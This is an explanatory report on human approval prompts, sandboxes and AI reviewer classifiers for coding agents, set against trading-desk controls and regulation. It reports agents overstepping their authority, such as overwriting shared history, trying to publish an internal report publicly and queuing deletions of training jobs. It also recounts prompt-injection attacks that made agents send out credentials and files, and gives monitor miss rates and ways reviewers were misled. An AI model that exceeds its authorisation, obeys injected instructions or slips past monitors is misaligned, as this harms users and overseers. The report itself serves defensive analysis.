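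| Cost of a delay | The price may move | The agent sits idle |
| Undoing a mistake | Only the part that has not traded | Easy for many file edits, impossible for leaked data |
| Training | Usually specialised | Anything from expert to none |

The most important difference is that a trader remembers the order they meant to place, while a developer who asked for a bug fix had no particular command in mind. The developer must work out what the command will do and whether the task calls for it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the approval prompt may not contain the information needed to do this. Whether "npm test" is harmless depends on the project's test program, but the prompt shows only the command that starts it.

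A developer who approves an agent's action is more like the manager who approved Citibank's Revlon payment than like a trader. Both approvers rely on an explanation from whoever prepared the action, which for the developer is the agent. If the agent has misunderstood its own command, its explanation will contain the same misunderstanding. But the developer, like other second approvers, has less reason than a trader to assume that the action is correct.

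A trader's warning also usually carries more information than an agent's approval prompt, provided the soft limit is well set. According to Anthropic, prompts based on the type of action can appear dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the prompt for running a test looks much the same as the one for deleting a shared database. The findings on false alarms therefore probably apply more strongly to these prompts than to warnings on a trading desk with sensible limits.

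Developers should face less time pressure than traders, because an agent can wait while they read and no price moves against them. The pressure they do face comes from wanting to do something else while the agent runs, as participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did. A person who returns from other work to answer a prompt has to reconstruct what the agent was doing, whereas a trader sees the warning seconds after typing the order.

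Agents' mistakes are often easier to reverse than mistaken trades, because version control lets a developer restore an edited file. It is therefore reasonable to approve many edits quickly. But the mistakes that are hard to reverse can also be harder to notice. A mistaken trade soon shows up in the firm's positions, as Citigroup's did, whereas a leaked password may go unnoticed until someone uses it. Approvers then get little feedback to teach them which requests deserved more care.

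Expertise helps less in approving an agent's actions than it does on a trading desk. A trader can see without calculating that an order for 40 times as many shares as a company has is absurd. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59 per cent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, the hardest of the ten supervision tasks they rated. People without a software background may not be able to read a command. The better results in Yan's experiment suggest that they can still make useful decisions if the prompt describes the consequence, such as permanently deleting a timesheet, and leaves out the tool's technical name.

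## Alternatives to asking a person every time an AI agent acts

Companies that build AI agents can reduce confirmation prompts by restricting what an agent can do, letting another AI model approve or block actions, or asking people to approve whole tasks instead of single steps. Most of these designs resemble controls that trading firms already use.

| Design | Closest counterpart in trading |
|---|---|
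| Restricted environment or spending cap | Hard limit |
| Automatic reviewer that stops only risky actions | Well-calibrated soft limit |
| Approval of a whole plan | Confirmation of a basket's total |
| Approval by someone other than the requester | Second approver |
| Delay or undo | Slow execution, or an exchange's power to cancel trades |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Order monitoring and the kill switch |

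### Restricted environments and spending caps

A sandbox works like a hard limit, because it blocks certain actions no matter who asks for them. In Claude Code's version, the operating system stops the agent's commands from changing files outside the project folder, and a separate program lets them connect only to approved sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent needs both restrictions because it could send passwords to a stranger if its network access were unlimited, and could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway if its file access were unlimited.

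The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A developer who used to face 500 prompts would still face 80. Anthropic does not say how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented, so this figure measures convenience and does not show whether the sandbox made the agent safer.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that looks for departures from the user's wishes had little to detect, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the theft every time.

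Sandboxes don't stop harm done through actions they allow. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's servers because it cannot run without them. Outside researchers showed that an attacker could exploit this connection with a file containing hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox had checked the destination but not whose account was receiving the files, much as Mizuho's terminal checked the price when the danger was the quantity. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry a key other than the user's.

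A sandbox may also cover less than its user assumes. The one built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other software run outside it, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*. To restrict those too, the user has to run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine.

Firms can combine hard limits with soft ones. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

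For agents that handle money, the simplest hard limit is a spending cap. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent US$250,000 instead of a small tip. A cap of US$100 per payment would have blocked the transfer. But a bot stuck in a loop could still lose the same sum in 2,500 payments, so the cap also needs a running total, like the one ESMA expects for child orders. A cap also can't stop a payment of the usual size from going to the wrong person.

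### Automatic reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many customers in August 2026, an AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review. The model, a classifier, decides whether to block most other actions. Its first stage decides quickly and errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

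The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. Citibank's manager had no such protection when he approved the Revlon payment. Removing what the agent has read also protects the classifier from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a file or web page.

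After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. It asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually just makes the agent try again, whereas each one on a trading desk uses up some of a person's attention.

OpenAI's Auto-review does the same job for Codex, but only for actions that would leave the sandbox. After the seven refusals in the snapshot described earlier, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

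The table shows the error rates the two companies have published. "Overstepping" means that the agent tried to help but did something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| Reviewer | What the company tested | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | – |
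| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Codex | Requests that OpenAI's users had approved | – | 0.9% |
| Codex | Artificial overstepping | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injection, three types | 0.7% | – |

Some of the blocked requests in the Codex row may have been blocked correctly, because users approve many requests without reading them. The low miss rate for prompt injection also depends on the type of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8 per cent, though they considered most of those cases too minor to block.

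The 17 per cent figure is the most realistic estimate of what auto mode misses, because it comes from actions agents really attempted. It is based on only 52 cases, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says it has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

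Anthropic also had to choose between a tight and a loose limit. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of overstepping but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

Evidence from ordinary use favours auto mode but is less reliable. In the flagged sessions described earlier, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4 per cent in auto mode and 6.3 per cent under manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

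Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that tested auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had missed before.

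Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. OpenAI's Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 per cent to 5.83 per cent. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer works than that Anthropic's does. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

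Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with a far less favourable result. Across 128 scenarios in which an agent managed servers with ambiguous permission, auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier does not check.

Two differences between this test and Anthropic's help explain the gap. The test used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, and the classifier is weakest at judging consent. The test also counted actions that the classifier never received, whereas Anthropic's 17 per cent covers only those that reached it. The independent figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to rely on auto mode for its servers because it includes everything that gets through, even if ordinary coding tasks would produce fewer misses.

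OpenAI's reviewer has a similar blind spot, because it does not examine anything the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless.

### Approving plans, and approval by someone else

When a developer approves a plan, one decision covers many actions. The equivalent in trading is a window that shows a basket's total, like the final confirmation that Citigroup's trader clicked through. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but it is less clear whether they catch dangerous plans, because Anthropic tested its paid testers with a planted dangerous command but not with a dangerous step in a plan.

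A person approving a plan also cannot see what the agent will do if something goes wrong halfway through. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The original plan could have been sensible. Plan approval would offer more protection if the software then allowed only the folders, sites and spending listed in the plan.

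A firm can also have someone other than the requester approve the riskiest steps. An engineer who did not start the task is less impatient to finish it, but has to find out what it is for. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many mistakes a human second approver would catch, so the hospital studies are the closest evidence.

An automatic reviewer is also a second approver. OpenAI keeps it separate from the working agent because an agent trying to complete a task may treat an approval as another obstacle. But if a company builds both from similar models, they may misread the same instruction in the same way. Adding another reviewer from the same company would then help little, by the earlier arithmetic on shared misunderstandings.

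When one agent delegates part of a job to another, the second agent treats the instructions as if they came from the user, so a step the user never authorised looks legitimate. Anthropic therefore has a classifier check the task at handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent, but by then it can only attach a warning.

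### Delay, undo and interruption

Version control is the main way to undo a coding agent's changes, and Anthropic cites it as a reason to let edits in the project folder go unreviewed. Another protection is a Claude Cowork folder setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. The independent server test shows a weakness in relying on undo. A developer can reverse an edit to a settings file, but if another system applies the new settings automatically, they may do damage before the developer reverses the edit.

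Delaying an action gives people time to notice a mistake, as it did for Citigroup's trader. An agent's software could hold deletions for an hour, but this helps only if someone checks the queue or a separate system compares the result with the expected one. The published tests of agents do not separately measure how much harm delay or undo prevents.

Monitoring lets the agent act freely while a person watches and can stop it. This works better for slow mistakes than fast ones. In another incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped the commands before they ran, but a person watching the screen might have had only seconds to stop them.

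Some harms leave nothing unusual in the logs. Anthropic points out that if hidden instructions lead an agent to send data through a connection it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. The virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork kept out companies' security software, so administrators could export activity logs afterwards but not watch events live.

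### A worked example: 500 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and one in 5,000 is harmful. Over 100 working days it takes 50,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The software could ask the developer to approve every action, or it could pick the riskiest 2 per cent and ask about only those 10 a day.

The detection rates are assumptions, based on results already described:

- **Asking about everything.** The developer catches 17 per cent of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts of the day and 5 per cent after that, like Anthropic's testers. The average is about 6 per cent.
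- **Choosing the riskiest 2 per cent.** These contain 85 per cent of the harmful actions. Anthropic's classifier caught 83 per cent while blocking 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, and its first stage caught 93 per cent while blocking 8.5 per cent, so 85 per cent is plausible.
- **Answering 10 prompts a day.** The developer catches either 17 per cent, like the testers early in a session, or 60 per cent, like the people in Yan's experiment who approved each action individually.

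| Design | Prompts a day | Harmful actions shown, out of 10 | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 500 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Ask about riskiest 2%, developer catches 17% | 10 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Ask about riskiest 2%, developer catches 60% | 10 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

The filter raises the share of prompts that concern a harmful action from one in 5,000 to one in 118. If reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds, the time the developer needs to read them all falls from more than four hours a day to five minutes.

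The filter helps only if fewer prompts make the developer more careful. A developer who still caught just 6 per cent would stop 0.5 harmful actions, slightly fewer than with no filter, because the software would let 1.5 through without a prompt. Yan's experiment is a reason for caution, since people who saw fewer prompts were less strict about them.

The result also depends on how many harmful actions the filter finds. If it found only 19 per cent, as auto mode did in the independent server test, even the careful developer would stop 1.1 of the 10. The less careful one would stop 0.3, half as many as with a prompt for every action.

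The software could instead block the riskiest 2 per cent outright. With the better filter, that would stop 8.5 of the 10 harmful actions but also refuse about ten harmless ones a day. The developer could tolerate this if the agent could usually find another way, but would find it maddening to have to step in each time.

Even the careful developer with the better filter misses 4.9 of the 10 harmful actions. If a sandbox made five of them impossible and the filter worked equally well on the rest, the developer would miss about 2.5.

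### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* explains that the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. According to the wording published by activemind.legal, those people must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

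None of these abilities is the same as approving every action. A system with firm limits, good monitoring and a working stop button could plausibly provide them while showing few prompts. Asking about every action might not provide them if the prompts are too obscure for anyone to interpret.

Article 14 also requires measures that help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law puts too much of this duty on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The repeated-dialog experiments support that criticism, since changing how the dialog worked greatly affected what people noticed. Awareness alone would also not reduce the number of prompts a person faces.

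The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on an identification until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Nurses in the children's hospital study almost never carried out this kind of independent check.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas'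 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those examples do not include trading or software development, so an agent that places orders or edits code will not fall under Article 14 merely because it acts by itself.

### What financial regulators say about agents

US brokers that use AI agents must follow the same rules that apply to any other technology. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, points to Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed supervisory system. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give. It asks firms to consider where people should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and how to restrict it, but doesn't require a particular answer.

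In January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and execute trades with varying degrees of human oversight. According to Almazora, FINRA suggested eleven months later that firms keep agents out of trading and payment systems, log their activity in detail and make clear who has the authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had told it they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The safeguards are suggestions, so a broker can still let an agent trade if the broker can justify how it supervises the agent.

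After the retail broker Robinhood introduced AI trading tools, US lawmakers questioned the SEC about whether agentic trading is safe, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

In the UK, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) predicts that AI will initiate transactions and carry out decisions "within agreed parameters". This describes a system based on limits more than on repeated approval. The review recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its rules. Chmiel (2026) reports in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* that by the time the review appeared in July, at least ten brokers had already connected AI agents to clients' live accounts, although no framework had been written for the practice.

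Existing duties still apply in the meantime. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects no change to the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their areas, or to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. It does expect the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the review says firms using AI tools to fight fraud should keep "meaningful human control" over decisions that affect fairness, accountability or harm to customers.

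Existing rules would require automatic hard limits on an AI agent that chooses orders for an EU investment firm, because the agent would fall under ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading. This requirement would apply even if a person clicked "approve" on each order.

### The case for asking every time

One argument for frequent approval is accountability. If a person approves each action, the firm knows who agreed to what, and nobody can blame the software. This matters when money is at stake because, as Finder reports, a trading agent's user is responsible for its mistakes.

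A click records that a person consented to an action, even if they weren't paying attention. Citigroup's records identified the trader who overrode the warnings, but regulators still held the firm responsible for its controls. A firm can assign responsibility without constant prompts by naming the person who sets an agent's limits and the person who approves exceptions. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

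A better argument for asking a person is that they may catch harms nobody foresaw. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overstepping and honest mistakes because it had examples of both, but a person who reads an unfamiliar command may sense that something is wrong even if no rule covers it. People also differ in what fools them, whereas a trick that fools one company's classifier may work against all its users at once.

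Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides a partial check on whether people catch the dangerous commands that a classifier misses. The classifier in auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or 5 per cent. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot as well. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have meant a prompt for every action. Because Anthropic already knew the commands were dangerous and the testers had nothing to lose, the result is weak evidence about harms that nobody had thought of.

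Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Asking every time is also practical for an agent that acts rarely. If it makes three payments a day, its owner can compare each one with the invoice.
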